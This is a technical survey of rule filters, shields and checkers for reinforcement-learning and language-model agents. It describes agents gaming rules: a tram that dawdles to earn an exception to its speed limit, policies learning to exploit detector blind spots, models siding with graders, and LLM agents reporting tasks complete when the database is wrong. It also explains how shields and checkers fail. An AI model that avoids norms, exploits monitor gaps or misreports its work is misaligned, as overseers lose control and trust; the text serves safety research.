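They proved that a policy with the highest return in this filtered world, run with the same filter, achieves the same return as the best policy that never violates the constraints. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can remain safe indefinitely. The result follows because such a filter leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces all others with permitted ones.

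Their experiments with a simulated car support the theorem. With a filter that checked each action by simulating its consequences, the car had no violations during training in either of two tasks, and its final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned network as its filter, provides evidence from the opposite case. When the policy no longer trained through the filter, its return fell because it did not adapt to the filter's interventions.

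So filtering doesn't have to make an agent worse at its task. The agent fails at the blocked bridge because the filter was added too late. But the theorem compares the agent only with other agents that follow the rules, and if the rules block every route, even the best of those will fail.

A hybrid agent's filter may also be imperfect. For example, the normative supervisor doesn't keep Pac-Man out of dead ends where every move breaks a rule, and eating a ghost there earns 200 points. An agent trained under the supervisor on the game score alone could learn to seek out these dead ends.

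The other condition is that the rules and the world stay the same. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, because the policy learns to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. What the policy learns about one filter may be wrong for another. Dargasz accepts that training under the filter gives up the full separation between the task policy and the moral reasoning. Neufeld and colleagues built their supervisor partly because an agent with norms embedded in its learning process must be retrained whenever those norms change.

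This problem is especially serious for the reason-based agent. It starts without rules, so its delivery policy first learns the shortest route. Each constraint the advisor adds can then block a route the policy relies on. The advisor can correct the rules quickly, but the robot may be stuck until its policy learns a route they allow.

A policy that received the rules as an input might avoid some of this retraining. Krasowski and colleagues suggest investigating whether agents should be told how a filter has reduced their options, and GRACE already passes the permitted set to its learned layer. However, that set covers only the current situation. At the left bridge, it would exclude pushing the person in front of the robot, but it would not indicate whether the right bridge was open. To plan a detour, the policy would have to predict what the rules will permit when the robot gets there. Learning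 to do this would probably require training under many sets of rules.

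## When the policy stops a rule from applying

A policy that can predict what the rules will permit may use its predictions to find a detour, but it may also steer towards a situation in which a rule no longer applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives the example of a tram that must keep to a speed limit unless it is behind schedule. The tram could leave and arrive on time without speeding. Instead, it waits at the stop to collect more passengers, falls behind schedule and then speeds without breaking the rule.

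*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) proposes remedies and benchmark cases for this problem, and Alcaraz's thesis defines it formally.

### What counts as avoidance

The definition relies on a distinction between failing to comply with a norm and violating it. Take a prohibition on *p* with an exception *q*:

$$(\text{not } q) \rightarrow F(p)$$

If a norm forbids *p* unless *q*, an agent fails to comply whenever it does *p*, but it violates the norm only if *q* is false. When *q* is true, the exception defeats the norm, much as a stronger rule defeats a weaker one. For example, a speeding tram fails to comply, but it commits a violation only if it is on schedule.

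Norm avoidance is a kind of non-compliance without violation. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ is norm avoidant if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does not comply with it, and neither of these excuses applies:

1. Something outside the agent defeated the norm, and no path to the agent's goal complies with it.
2. The defeat happened on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

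The wording in the thesis is stricter and makes a step avoidant if either excuse fails. But one excuse must be enough, because the first requires an outside cause and the second is meant for defeats that the agent brings about, so almost nothing would satisfy both. Alcaraz also counts it as correct for a car to drive on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the only road, which satisfies only the first.

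If a signal failure delays the tram and only speeding will get it to the next stop on time, speeding is a legitimate use of the exception. If the tram dawdles to collect fares and then speeds, it avoids the norm. Avoiding a norm is different from reward hacking, though an agent can do both at once. A tram rewarded each time its doors open might open and close them all day without carrying anyone, and so fail at its task. The dawdling tram does its task well but defeats the purpose of the speed limit.

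People avoid norms too. Alcaraz cites the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which studies attribute partly to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside. Deontic logicians have discussed the problem since the 1990s, using examples such as the rule that a cottage may have a fence only if it is by the sea. Many exceptions depend on facts that an agent can control more easily than the location of a cottage.

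### Why exceptions attract a reward-maximiser

Every exception to a default rule lets the agent do something otherwise forbidden in certain states. If the forbidden act earns reward, those states become more valuable, and reinforcement learning spreads that value back to the steps that lead there. For example, eating a ghost earns Pac-Man 200 points, and each step loses him one. Without discounting, he could take 199 steps to reach a state where he may eat a ghost and still have a net gain.

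Heavier penalties don't stop an agent from avoiding the conditions that trigger a rule, because avoidance incurs no penalty. Giving norms strict priority over the task doesn't stop it either, because complying and avoiding both have zero expected violations, so the task reward breaks the tie in favour of avoiding.

The same incentive could arise in the bridge world. Suppose there is only one bridge and a pedestrian never leaves it, so the ban on pushing blocks every delivery. If somebody falls into the water on the far side, a higher-ranked duty of rescue defeats the ban, and the robot knocks the pedestrian off the bridge on its way to help. If the bridge stays clear afterwards, a delivery policy trained inside the complete agent could learn to wait at the bridge until somebody falls in.

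In the orange-ghost example from Alcaraz's thesis, an exception meant for self-defence applies whenever Pac-Man is next to the ghost. He can hardly eat a ghost without getting close to it, so the exception covers much of what the rule forbids. Alcaraz attributes the example to Neufeld and colleagues, but it is not among the eight sets of norms they list for their experiments.

Two of those sets do contain exceptions that Pac-Man can trigger himself. One is the all-or-nothing rule, and the other is a narrower "switch" rule, under which a violation lifts the ban only for ghosts of the same colour. Pac-Man committed 57 violations in 1,000 games under the switch rule and 55 under the all-or-nothing rule, but the switch rule's exception let him eat only 11 more ghosts, compared with 42 under the all-or-nothing rule. If the prospect of extra ghosts had drawn him into the first violation, the more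 generous exception should have produced more violations, but it produced slightly fewer. These results therefore show that the agent used an exception, but they are weak evidence that it sought one out.

Alcaraz also cites experiments in which Neufeld's agent violated norms in deadlocks it could have avoided entering. The agent planned badly there too, but the norms it broke were still in force, so the formal definition doesn't cover these cases. Alcaraz's own taxi world is a closer match, because the agents there learned to wait for an exception to the speed limit.

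### Chance, side effects and pretexts

When an exception arises by chance, the definition counts using it as avoiding the norm if the agent could have reached its goal without it. A car that finds the road blocked may drive on the pavement only if there is no detour. This works for emergencies, but many exceptions are not meant as a last resort. Suppose a bus lane is open to all cars after seven in the evening. A driver who takes it at eight is using the exception as intended, but the definition still counts this as avoiding the norm because the ordinary lane would also have led home.

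*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) provides a test of this kind of permission. Its Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but an unconditional exception lets him eat blue ones. One of the paper's learning algorithms produced agents that ate an average of 1.90 blue ghosts per game and a forbidden ghost about once in 19 games. They scored 1,214 points on average, compared with 869 for agents trained with the same algorithm under the full ban. Few people would call eating blue ghosts a loophole, but because Pac-Man can win without eating any ghost, the definition would class every blue ghost he eats as norm avoidance.

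The definition also has to distinguish between an agent that causes an exception to escape the rule and one that causes it for another purpose. Alcaraz illustrates both with an agent on a smart grid that may buy energy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. In one version, the agent deliberately draws too little so that it can buy cheap energy and store it. In the other, it has too little because it gives some of its share to its neighbours, and then it buys. The second version is acceptable under the definition because the designer listed sharing as a goal. Otherwise, the same behaviour would count as avoidance.

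A single run can't show why the agent went short, because the policy has one estimate of total reward for each action, which doesn't show which part of the reward determined the choice. A better test would be to change the rule and retrain the agent. If a tram still waits for passengers when lateness no longer lifts the speed limit, the exception wasn't needed to explain its waiting.

Even this test can be inconclusive. Suppose the tram loses 4 points by waiting, but gains 3 from the extra passengers and 2 from the chance to speed. It waits, for a net gain of 1. It would leave on time if either benefit disappeared, so both explain its behaviour equally well.

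The same difficulty arises with language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. They found that versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning continued.

Alcaraz argues that artificial agents are in one way easier to deal with than people, because their designers may hold them to a stricter standard. A law against adopting dogs for the wrong reason would be unfair to genuine dog lovers, but an artificial agent has no comparable rights. The proposed remedies therefore depend on whether the agent made the exception more likely and then used it, not on what it intended.

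### Learning who caused the exception

The remedies extend lexicographic selection by adding several estimates to the usual one for task reward.

After each step, the agent receives two signals for every norm *n*. C is −1 if the agent failed to comply and 0 otherwise. D is −1 if an exception defeats the norm and 0 otherwise. Together they identify violations:

$$V = \min(0,\; C - D)$$

If the tram speeds while on time, C is −1 and D is 0, so V is −1. If it speeds while late, C and D are both −1, so V is 0. Another signal, G, is 1 when the agent reaches a goal.

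The agent learns its task estimate, Q*ᴿ*, by ordinary Q-learning. For goals, it adds up the signals without discounting them, so a goal counts the same however late the agent reaches it. For C, D and V, it uses a different update. With *x* standing for any of the three signals and α for the learning rate, the update is

$$Q_x(s,a,n) \leftarrow Q_x(s,a,n) + \alpha\Big(\min\big(x,\; \max_{a'} Q_x(s',a',n)\big) - Q_x(s,a,n)\Big)$$

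The estimate uses the minimum instead of the usual sum because an exception may last for many steps. With a sum, a tram that was late for ten steps would get −10 and one that was late for three would get −3, although each had defeated the norm once. With the minimum, both get −1. When outcomes are uncertain, the estimate approaches the negative of the probability that the event will happen at least once, assuming the agent does its best to prevent it from then on.

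Under this update, if one violation is certain, a path with five violations of the same norm looks no worse than a path with one. Alcaraz therefore lets the designer add up violations instead when their number or duration matters.

The agent then uses the estimate for D to assign responsibility. It is responsible for defeating a norm if it took action *a* when some other action *x* had a better estimate:

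$$\exists x \in A(s): \; Q_D(s,x,n) > Q_D(s,a,n)$$

The agent remembers this for later steps. A tram is responsible for being late if it waits when it could have left on time, but not if a signal failure holds it up.

The test works well when the outcomes of actions are certain, but it is too strict when they aren't. Suppose a car can take a short road with a 2% chance of a fallen tree or a longer one with a 1% chance. If it takes the short road and finds a tree, it counts as responsible for the blockage. It would then have to stop, even if driving on the pavement were the only way to continue. A tolerance margin would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much extra risk an agent may take before it counts as responsible.

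From these estimates, the agent learns a further one, Q*ᶜ*†, which counts non-compliance only with norms that the agent itself defeated. The three remedies use the estimates in different orders:

| Remedy | Order of priorities |
|---|---|
| Lex | Fewest violations; least use of exceptions it caused; most reward |
| Lex-C | Fewest violations; least use of exceptions it caused; most goals reached; most compliance, even where an exception applies; most reward |
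| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but with an excuse for exceptions it caused on a compliant path to a goal |

Unlike Lex, Lex-C needs information about goals, because it has to detect when a compliant detour leads to the same goal. Lex-O allows for side effects. It accepts the use of an exception if the agent earlier took the best step towards some goal, with as few violations as possible and without expecting to exploit any norm it had defeated.

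### Six test cases

Alcaraz tested the remedies in small deterministic worlds. The worlds vary in whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, whether a compliant path leads to the goal, and whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by defeating the norm. Two of the eight combinations make no sense, because the agent can't reach a second goal by defeating a norm that something else has already defeated.

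| Situation | Norm defeated by | Compliant path | Second goal | Correct behaviour | Remedies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, blocked road | Obstacle | No | No | Use the pavement | All |
| Car, blocked road with a detour | Obstacle | Yes | No | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| Grid agent draws too little energy | Agent | No | No | Draw the full amount and don't buy | All |
| Grid agent shares its energy | Agent | No | Yes | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
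| Tram waits for passengers | Agent | Yes | No | Leave on time | All |
| Tram waits at a very busy stop | Agent | Yes | Yes | Wait, then keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | All |

A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in just the first of the six cases. Lex succeeded in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. When two paths tied under a remedy, Alcaraz counted the worse one, so ties did not inflate the results.

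Lex failed in the detour case because the car hadn't caused the obstacle and so was free to take the more rewarding route over the pavement. Lex-C's only failure depends on a moral judgement. Its grid agent shared energy with the neighbours but then didn't buy any, and Alcaraz thinks it should do both. According to the thesis, anyone who disagrees can regard Lex-C as correct in every case.

The cases vary the same factors as the definition, so Lex-O's perfect score mainly confirms that it carries out the definition in simple worlds. The score doesn't show how often the remedy would prevent avoidance in a world with chance events, many norms or inaccurate estimates. Lex-O's excuse could also become a loophole, because if the designer lists a minor goal that happens to defeat a norm, the agent can pursue that goal first and then use the exception for profit. Lex-C would prevent this, but it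 would also make Pac-Man pass up blue ghosts he is allowed to eat, unless eating them improved his chances of winning.

A designer could instead narrow the exception in the symbolic layer. The rule could lift the tram's speed limit only for delays outside the tram's control, with a label that records whether the tram stayed past its departure time. An overseer could read and correct this rule more easily than a set of learned estimates. But a tram that waited for a passenger in a wheelchair would also lose the exemption, unless the rule had a further exception. Alcaraz doubts that careful drafting can solve the problem, because designers of computer systems have often overlooked conceptual flaws, and knows of no method that guarantees the absence of norm avoidance.

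Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents are involved. Two trams could delay each other, so that both are allowed to speed although neither caused its own delay. The remedies track only how an agent's actions affect the norms that apply to that same agent, and Alcaraz leaves this kind of cooperation as an open problem.

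## When the two layers act on different facts

A tram that dawdles until it is allowed to speed really is late, so its rules and its policy at least act on the same facts. In other cases they may not, because the rules use only labels, while the policy uses raw observations such as camera images, and the labels have to be derived from what is observed. In Dargasz's simulation, the program reads the labels from the true state of the grid, so they are always correct. A robot on a real shore would need a detector, probably a neural network, which would sometimes get the labels wrong.

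Write *L*(*s*) for the labels that are true in state *s*, and *L̂*(*o*) for the labels the detector outputs from observation *o*. A *recognition error* occurs when

$$\hat{L}(o) \neq L(s)$$

The detector has then either missed a true label or added a false one.

### A missed label in the bridge world

Suppose somebody falls into the water while the robot is heading for the bridge, and glare hides them from the detector.

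1. The label D is true, but the detector outputs no labels.
2. The symbolic layer checks which default rules have a true premise. "If D, rescue" is not triggered, so no rule binds and the robot has no duty.
3. The filter has no obligation to compare the robot's steps with, so it lets every step through.
4. The delivery policy takes the shortest route, and the person drowns.

Every component after the detector worked as specified. The inference was valid, the filter enforced every obligation it received, and the policy delivered the parcel quickly. An overseer can't find the fault by reading the rules, because the duty of rescue is there and correctly ranked. Someone has to compare the detector's output with what was on the shore.

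The missing information may be available elsewhere in the robot. Dargasz's risk network uses the positions of the robot and the pedestrian to estimate whether a step will push somebody in. But the filter uses that estimate only when the label B has activated the ban on pushing, so if the detector misses B, even a risk estimate close to 1 has no effect.

The detector can also output D when the water is empty. The rescue network then takes control with nobody to rescue, and the parcel waits until the label disappears. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed people but increases false alarms, so someone has to decide how many interrupted deliveries are acceptable to avoid missing one person. Setting the detector's sensitivity is as much a moral choice as setting the risk threshold that Dargasz calls an ethical hyperparameter.

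GRACE has more places where the facts can differ, because each module receives its own observations. Jahn and colleagues also allow the Guard to interpret its observations with neural components. A Guard with a better camera might detect the drowning person and still let the robot walk past, because it checks proposals only against the permitted set it receives. The advisor usually lacks the full state too, and may observe different things from the agent.

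### What a shield's guarantee assumes

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. Even with a perfect model of the environment, a shield that relies on a faulty detector looks up the safe actions for the wrong state.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build the detector's errors into the shield. They start with an ordinary shield Ω, which gives the safe actions Ω(*s*) for each true state *s*. Since the agent can't observe the state directly, their shield maintains a *belief* *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each action and detector output. The probability that action *a* is safe is then

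$$\varphi_a(b) = \sum_{s\,:\,a \in \Omega(s)} b(s)$$

and the shield allows the action if this is at least some threshold β.

Updating the belief requires the detector's error rates. Engineers have to estimate these from a limited number of labelled examples, so Scarbro and Mangal use a range for each rate. They allow an action only if it reaches the threshold under every belief consistent with those ranges.

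Their worked example fits the bridge. Suppose the bridge is either clear or occupied, and stepping south is safe only if it is clear. The robot's initial belief that it is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector outputs "clear" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the bridge is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is occupied. After the detector outputs "clear", the lowest possible belief that the bridge is clear is

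$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is 0.87. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would arrive at 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, that shield would let the robot step onto the bridge, while Scarbro and Mangal's would stop it.

They prove that

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\big] \ge \lambda$$

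Here 𝒟 is the set of labelled examples, γ is the minimum probability that an action from Ω keeps the agent safe for one more step, and λ is the confidence that the ranges contain the true error rates. The theorem also assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and that the model of how actions change the world is exact. Fog that was absent from the labelled examples could push the error rates outside their ranges and void the guarantee. The bound weakens quickly over time. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.36 over 20 steps and less than 0.01 over 100.

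Two of their tests show what uncertain perception costs. In one, a simulated aircraft has to follow the centre line of a runway, with detector errors based on real camera data. In the other, an agent has to avoid obstacles on a grid where 50 states produce only three different observations. A run fails if the agent becomes unsafe, and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. For each shield, Scarbro and Mangal chose the threshold with the fewest failures:

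| What the shield uses | Runway: failed / stuck | Obstacles: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% | about 1–2% / 98–99% |
| One belief, from estimated error rates | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| Every belief within the ranges | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |

Given the true state, the shields would have allowed only actions certain to stay safe in these models, so the failures come from perception. Considering every possible belief reduced failures in both tests, but on the obstacle grid it also cut the share of runs that finished safely from 32% to 14%. A third test, balancing a pole on a cart, showed almost no difference between the methods because each observation nearly identified the state.

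The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a detector that outputs a set of possible states, which should contain the true state with a chosen probability. In Scarbro and Mangal's runway comparison, the shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%. Getting stuck may be acceptable for a robot whose only duty is not to push anyone, but a robot that also has a duty of rescue breaks it by standing still while somebody is drowning.

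Recognition errors also affect training when the rules determine the reward, as in Neufeld's norm-guided learning. Suppose the detector misses a fraction *m* of violations and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless steps. If a step violates a norm with probability *v*, its expected penalty, in units of the intended one, is

$$f + (1 - m - f)\,v$$

If these error rates are the same everywhere and *m* + *f* is less than 1, a step that is more likely to violate a norm still has a higher expected penalty. But with *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, committing a violation raises the expected penalty by only 0.7 of the intended amount. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards may then commit violations that the full penalty would have deterred. Uneven errors are worse. If the detector always misses people in the shade, pushing them there carries no penalty, and the policy can learn to do so.

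### Labels that acquire the wrong meaning

A detector can also make consistent errors that never show up in training. Labelled images are expensive, so designers of neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, often train the detector through the rules. They provide only the correct final decisions, and the network is trained to produce labels that lead the rules to those decisions.

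*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system makes correct decisions from labels that have the wrong meaning. In the paper's main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes every decision correctly. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

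The same thing could happen at the bridge. Suppose the robot learns its labels only from whether it should interrupt its delivery, under the rule

$$(B \vee D) \leftrightarrow \textit{interrupt}$$

If nobody is on the bridge or in the water, the detector must output neither label, because any other output would lead to the wrong decision. In the other three cases (B alone, D alone, or both), the correct decision is to interrupt, and the detector can output any of these three combinations. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of labelling the four cases, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. All 27 score perfectly, and more training data wouldn't separate them, because the data already covers every situation.

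One of the 26 shortcuts swaps B and D. If the robot later receives the separate rules about pushing and rescue and then encounters a drowning person, it will derive only a duty not to push anyone and carry on with its delivery.

To state the condition formally, let *g* be the true labels, α(*g*) the labels the detector outputs and κ(*c*) the decision that the rules derive from labels *c*. In the simplest case, where the detector always labels the same situation in the same way, α is a reasoning shortcut if

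$$\alpha(g) \neq g \text{ for some } g, \quad\text{but}\quad \kappa(\alpha(g)) = \kappa(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in training}$$

If no such α exists, a system that fits unlimited data perfectly must have learned the right labels. Marconato and colleagues' version of this theorem assumes that each observation determines the true labels and that those labels determine the decision. It also assumes that the system can't gain by hedging between labels that lead to different decisions.

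Training on more kinds of decision can rule out shortcuts. If the designer also trains the robot on whether to head for the water, which depends only on D, the detector can confuse only the two cases where somebody is drowning, one with the bridge clear and one with it occupied. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 labellings, three of them shortcuts. Adding a decision that depends only on B eliminates those three. But the decisions then reveal the labels, so the designer has saved little work.

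Other remedies also involve a trade-off between cost and reliability:

- *Labelled examples* are the most direct remedy. Marconato and colleagues report that they prevented all shortcuts in several arithmetic and logic benchmarks, but not in a driving benchmark based on dashcam images.
- *Prototypes* need fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses this method, which ties each concept to a few examples and classifies new inputs by their similarity to them. It had the same successes and the same failure on the driving images.
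- *Checking the rules before training* can reveal whether they allow more than one meaning for the symbols. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) provides algorithms for this check and for repairing the problem.
- *Training several detectors* to find different shortcuts doesn't remove them but shows where they are. If the detectors disagree about B and D, an overseer knows which labels not to trust.

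A network can also satisfy a rule trivially. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy "if P, then Q" by always outputting "not P". A detector trained only to make the robot comply with "if D, rescue" could therefore learn never to output D, and the robot would always comply with the rule without rescuing anyone.

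Marconato and colleagues find similar problems in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door, while avoiding lava. Swapping the labels for the pickaxe and the gem didn't change the reward, but such swaps can cause failures when the agent reuses the labels in another task.

Dargasz's agent avoids reasoning shortcuts because its labels come directly from the simulation. The risk would arise if a designer replaced them with a detector trained through the agent's rules.

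### Rule checkers for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, for example to send a file or cancel a booking. Whether a rule applies often depends on facts in a message or database, such as whether a fare is refundable. In the therapy case, the assistant would have to judge from a patient's words whether harm was foreseeable.

Sometimes the model does not have the facts it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, but the folder listing does not show this. In 60 risky cases of this kind, each of five models committed 54 to 59 violations.

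Wu and Gong's checker, Sentinel, has access to the missing facts. It stores people, documents and their restrictions in a graph. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a copy of the graph, tests the result against seven rules, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. The work per check is proportional to the number of changes the action would make to the graph. Sentinel classified 93.0% of cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for a content-only filter. However, Wu and Gong designed the benchmark, the graph and the rules together, and every type of violation has a matching rule. The result therefore shows what a checker can do with the right facts, but not how hard it is for a company to collect them and keep them current.

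Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an airline agent whose database contained the relevant facts. The agent had the airline's policy in writing, but its tools would carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation the policy forbade. Reddy and colleagues added four small programs, called gates, that check a proposed change against the database before it takes effect. If a gate rejects the change, it gives a reason, and the agent can try something else.

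With the gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A second set of 750 runs showed almost the same improvement. The gates need no extra model calls, so they add very little overhead. Their accuracy varied widely. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked something, while another gate was right only 5% of the time. Blocking a mistake doesn't ensure that the agent recovers from it. On tasks where a gate intervened at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of those runs still failed.

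Rule checks often raise false alarms because the information they need was never labeled. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs in which its rule checks raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary text, but the check used only a list of approved recipients. In another case, a rule against more than three identical requests, meant to catch agents stuck in a loop, flagged an agent that had good reason to reread a list.

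A language model could have read the user's approval, but using one as a judge has other drawbacks. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) considers a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days in microseconds, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgement, and asking a model takes seconds and uses tokens. A program that only looks for any mention of a conflict will certify compliance that nobody has assessed. Errors also accumulate in long rules. If a rule has ten parts and the system has an independent 95% chance of handling each correctly, it gets the whole rule right only about 60% of the time.

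*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses one model both to extract facts from the conversation and to judge whether they satisfy each condition of the policy. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, while the user's choices and consent can come from messages. Accepting consent from messages should avoid many false alarms over approvals given in ordinary text. But the checker uses the same model as the agent, so both may misread a message in the same way. If the model wrongly concludes that a customer has consented, its judgement that the action complies will follow logically from that error.

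Mathematical proof doesn't remove this problem. *Tether* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that a set of 24 rules preserves seven safety properties over every finite sequence of actions the rules allow. The proof covers abstract actions on data with labels such as "secret", so the agent can leak a secret file that nobody has labeled without contradicting the proof. *interwhen* (2026) also uses Lean to prove that its checking programs match a formal specification, but people still have to confirm that the specification matches the written policy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record of an agent's actions contains as on what the rule language can express.

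Some checks are easier because they don't involve obligations. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that catches 95.8% of invalid computer commands before they run, while wrongly flagging 10.0% of valid ones. But a valid command can still delete the wrong customer's records.

A guardrail can also work without explicit labels. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail that works within the model's internal representation of the world and replaces risky actions with safer ones. In simulated driving and online shopping, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance. This approach avoids translation into labels but gives up readable rules that an overseer could check or correct.

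### Why written reasoning is not a symbolic layer

When a language model writes out its reasoning before acting, it may cite a rule, state the facts and draw a conclusion, much as a symbolic layer would. But the same network writes the reasoning and chooses the action, and nothing forces the action to follow from the reasoning. A model could write that a ticket is non-refundable and then cancel it anyway.

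Reddy and colleagues measured a related gap between an agent's instructions and its actions. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, and the agent could still tell the user that the task was complete. They found the same kind of failure in GPT-5.2, a stronger model, which attempted forbidden changes in 43 of 250 runs with the gates on. These figures show that stating a policy in the prompt is not enough to enforce it, though they don't measure how often a model's written reasoning contradicts its next action.

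The airline agent was also inconsistent. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs but completed only 8.0% of tasks in all five attempts, even though Reddy and colleagues had set the model's randomness to the minimum. A symbolic layer, by contrast, derives the same obligations whenever it receives the same rules and facts.

A correct answer also does not show that the model used the expected reasoning. Marconato and colleagues discuss a question that asks in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A model can arrive at Bloemfontein without first identifying Tolkien, just by associating the city with the Orange Free State. They also report that language models asked to write concepts and programs for a task can give their symbols the wrong meaning and still achieve high accuracy.

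A designer can connect a model's text to a real symbolic layer. The model might extract "fare: non-refundable" from a booking, a program would derive that cancelling is forbidden, and a gate would block the request. The agent could then not violate the derived prohibition, although the extracted fact might still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compared a rule program with a language model that received structured facts and explicit policy guidance. The language model gave encouraging results, but it performed worse with the same facts when the guidance was removed. Unlike the rule program, it also used tokens for every decision.

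## How feedback changes the rules, and how it can reach the wrong layer

A person can drown near the robot because the detector missed them, because the robot has no rule about rescue, or because its rescue network steers it the wrong way. An advisor on the shore sees the same failure in all three cases and makes the same criticism. The bridge agents always apply that criticism to the rules, even when the detector or the network caused the failure.

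### From a criticism to a rule

In the design by Baum and colleagues, the advisor's criticism is a pair (φ, X), where φ is the obligation the robot should have met and X is the label that gave rise to it. When a program acts as the advisor, it derives all the obligations that held in the previous state, checks the robot's action against them, and reports one that the action violated.

The robot starts with no rules and no rankings. Let S* be the proper scenario it acted on, meaning the set of rules it accepted. It then processes the pair in three steps:

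1. It adds the rule X → φ, unless it already has that rule.
2. It ranks the rule above every rule in S*.
3. It closes the order transitively. If one rule outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first now outranks the third as well.

With 𝒟 for the set of rules and ⁺ for the transitive closure, the update is

$$\mathcal{D} \leftarrow \mathcal{D} \cup \{X \to \varphi\} \qquad\quad < \;\leftarrow\; \big(< \,\cup\, \{\delta < (X \to \varphi) : \delta \in S^*\}\big)^{+}$$

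Dargasz added the transitive closure, which the 2024 algorithm lacks. In the bridge world, with rule 1 for not pushing (B → C) and rule 2 for rescue (D → R), the robot might learn as follows:

| Labels | Rules acted on | What the robot did | Advisor returns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | Walked past a drowning person | (R, D) | Adds rule 2 |
| B | none | Pushed a pedestrian into the water | (C, B) | Adds rule 1 |
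| B and D, duties in conflict | rule 1, picked at random | Idled | (R, D) | Ranks rule 2 above rule 1 |

Whether the robot learns the ranking depends on luck. If it happens to pick rule 2 in the conflict, it does what this advisor wants, receives no feedback and learns no ranking. With fair draws, it has a one-in-eight chance of still having no ranking after three conflicts. In the main experiment, Dargasz gave the robot 100 episodes of feedback after training its networks, and it learned both rules and the advisor's ranking.

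The robot can also learn a ranking that nobody intended. Suppose it has only rule 1, and it could reach a drowning person without endangering the pedestrian on the bridge. It carries on with its delivery, and the advisor returns (R, D). Because the robot was acting on rule 1, step 2 ranks the new rule above rule 1, although the duties were compatible and the advisor never compared them. This ranking is harmless if the advisor puts rescue first, as the one in the experiments did, but it is wrong if the advisor thinks that not pushing should come first.

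### How the therapy assistant learns to report a risk

Jahn and colleagues work through a similar update in their Case 3. The therapy assistant has only its privacy rule and its wish rule when a patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself.

The Moral Module classifies the patient's location as sensitive, so the permitted set contains only "protect this location". An effective call to the emergency services would disclose the location, so the learned layer proposes doing nothing, and the Guard approves because this keeps the location private. The advisor then returns the triple (idle, report the risk, harm was foreseeable). Since "report the risk" was not in the permitted set, the Moral Module attributes the error to its rules. It adds the risk rule and ranks it above the privacy rule.

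In GRACE, the new rule outranks every rule that was triggered in the criticised case, whereas in the bridge agents it outranks only the rules the robot had accepted. Both give the same ranking in Case 3, where only the privacy rule was triggered. They can differ when two rules are tied, because a bridge agent that acted on one of them ranks the new rule above only that one and may need another criticism to rank it above the other.

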